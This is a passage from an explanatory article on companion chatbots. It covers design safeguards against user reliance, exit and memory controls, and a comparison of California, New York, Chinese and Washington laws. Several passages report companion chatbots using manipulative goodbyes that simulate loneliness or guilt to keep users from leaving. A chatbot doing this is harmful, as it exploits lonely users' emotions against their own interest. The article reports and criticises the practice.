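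A ban also has drawbacks. The teenager who tried out pronouns with a chatbot would lose a place to do that, and some of those affected would move to an app with fewer protections. Checking ages properly can require an identity document or a face scan, while guessing age from behaviour will misclassify some adults as children. The better evidence on benefits comes from adults, so it is hard to weigh what teenagers would gain from a ban against what they would lose.

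Making it easy to leave has fewer drawbacks. De Freitas and colleagues' study of manipulative goodbyes found one app that didn't use them, and a plain "good night" has no downside for the user. Namvarpour and colleagues also recommend letting people pause a companion, reset part of its memory or take its history elsewhere, without being told that the character will suffer. When a company ends a service, they recommend that it give users notice and help with the transition.

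Soulmate users had about a week's notice, and many spent it saving what they could. Longer notice would have given them time to export conversations and tell a friend what was happening. But an archive could also make it easier for someone to keep reviving a companion and watching it fail, as the Reddit user did. Companies should still offer the archive, since it contains the user's own words. They could let people save it as something to read without encouraging them to rebuild the character.

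### Responding to repeated signs of reliance

A company could also respond to how someone uses the chatbot instead of how long they use it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest matching the response to the pattern:

| Repeated pattern | Possible response |
|---|---|
| The user lets the AI judge their feelings | Ask for the user's own view first, or offer several interpretations |
| The AI is becoming the user's only support | Encourage them to consider other people |
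| The user is often distressed about the relationship | Explain that the chatbot's behaviour, memory or personality may change |

The response to deference looks the most promising. If Ruth asked again whether she was right to be angry with her brother, the chatbot could ask what she thought he had meant before offering an opinion. That would be useful even if the detector had misjudged her. The response to distress is riskier, because telling someone who fears losing a companion that it may change could make the fear worse.

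To find these patterns, though, a company has to analyse intimate conversations over weeks or months. The resulting record of who is lonely and dependent would be sensitive, and a company could use it to keep those people in the app. Nguyen and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible and giving users some control over it. They also think more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence. A weak signal might justify a question in the chat, but an automated detector alone shouldn't cut someone off or alert another person.

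OpenAI has announced a more intrusive safeguard that would let adults name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI could notify when the user may need additional support. Because the user chooses the contact in advance, this is easier to defend than a surprise message to a relative. It could still go wrong if the user later became afraid of the contact.

These safeguards remain largely untested. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers who ran the Character.AI survey hope to identify interventions such as usage limits or directing people to human support. They are still working out which chatbot features are associated with low wellbeing, so it is too early to say whether either intervention would improve it.

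### Can a safeguard hurt a lonely person?

A reminder that the chatbot isn't human may feel like a rejection to a lonely user who has just typed "you're the only one I can tell." It may also be no use, because most people already know they are talking to software, as did the teenager who felt guilty about hurting a chatbot.

None of the loneliness trials tested reminding people during a painful conversation that they were talking to a chatbot, but some of their results are relevant to the objection. People who knew that Jessie was a chatbot still felt less lonely after talking to it. Telling people at the start therefore doesn't seem to remove the short-term relief, and requiring this disclosure is reasonable.

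Making companion chatbots emotionally colder does appear to have drawbacks. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the caring companion relieved loneliness much more than an assistant that avoided emotional replies. But the experiment compared different chatbots, and no participant lost a companion they already knew. Replika's 2023 update came closer to testing a sudden change, and it clearly upset users, though partly because some had lost a feature they had paid for.

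Nguyen and colleagues point out that a mistaken intervention may interrupt a relationship that someone finds supportive, while a missed warning may leave a person to get worse. The sensible approach is to avoid sudden changes of tone. A chatbot can keep a kind tone while it asks about Dan, suggests going to bed or admits that it can't judge a brother it has never met. A fairly simple trial could test whether lonely users take this any better than a pop-up.

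### What the laws require

The best-known American laws written for AI companions are New York's, which took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. China's national internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and final measures took effect in July 2026. The Chinese column below describes the draft, and some details changed in the final measures.

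| | California | New York | China (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | When a reasonable person could think the chatbot was human, and always to known minors | At the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day | A prominent notice that the user is talking to an AI |
| Reminders | Every three hours for known minors, including a suggestion to take a break | Every three hours for everyone, stating that the chatbot isn't human | A prompt to pause after two hours of continuous use |
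| Crises | A published protocol on suicide and self-harm, with referral to crisis services | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts, with referral to crisis services | A person takes over if a user explicitly threatens suicide and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Measures against sexual content, and a warning that companions may not suit some minors | No separate rules in the 2025 law | A special mode, and a guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
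| Memory | No controls | Part of the definition, but no controls | A way to delete chat data, and separate consent before the company trains models on it |
| Reliance | Only the break reminders | No direct rule | Companies must assess dependence, step in when it is serious and not make it a design goal |

New York's law is unusual because it defines AI companions partly by their memory. It covers a chatbot only if it keeps information from earlier sessions to personalise the relationship, asks emotional questions without prompting, and carries on a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that kept nothing between sessions might therefore fall outside the law, no matter how attached its users became. Yet the law gives users no right to see, correct or delete what a companion remembers.

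California's broader definition covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, with exceptions for products such as customer-service bots. General assistants could fall under it when people use them for companionship. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

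Both American laws are much stronger on suicide than on reliance. From July 2027, California companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how many people seem unable to stop using the product. A reminder every three hours will also never reach many people who rely on a companion every day, because their conversations are too short, like Ruth's twenty minutes.

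The Chinese draft deals with reliance most directly. It would require companies to provide an easy way to leave, prohibit them from obstructing users who want to stop, and require notice before a service goes offline. It would also ban chatbots from simulating older users' relatives, which would rule out some of the chatbots that mourners in Li and Lan's study found comforting. The final measures go further on minors by prohibiting virtual partners and relatives for them.

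But a company can't assess dependence without examining what users say and do. The rule therefore requires the kind of monitoring that worries Nguyen and colleagues, and it relies on detectors that make many mistakes when serious dependence is rare. Users in China might face less pressure when leaving the app but have less privacy while using it.

Washington State's narrower 2026 law, which takes effect in January 2027, prohibits techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a companion chatbot, such as simulating loneliness or guilt when the user tries to leave. A regulator can check this by saying goodbye to the chatbot and reading the reply, without collecting anyone's private conversations. The rule would be worth extending to adults, since these replies worked on them in the farewell experiments.

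California and New York also enforce their laws differently. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they assess companion chatbots' effects on children, without making any finding against them.

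Existing privacy laws can apply to the memories a companion chatbot stores. In 2025, Italy's data-protection authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million, partly because the company lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had no effective age checks. Regulators can impose such a fine without proving that anyone became dependent on the chatbot. The fine can make a company more careful about what it stores, but it won't stop a chatbot from using a lawfully stored memory to keep a lonely user talking.
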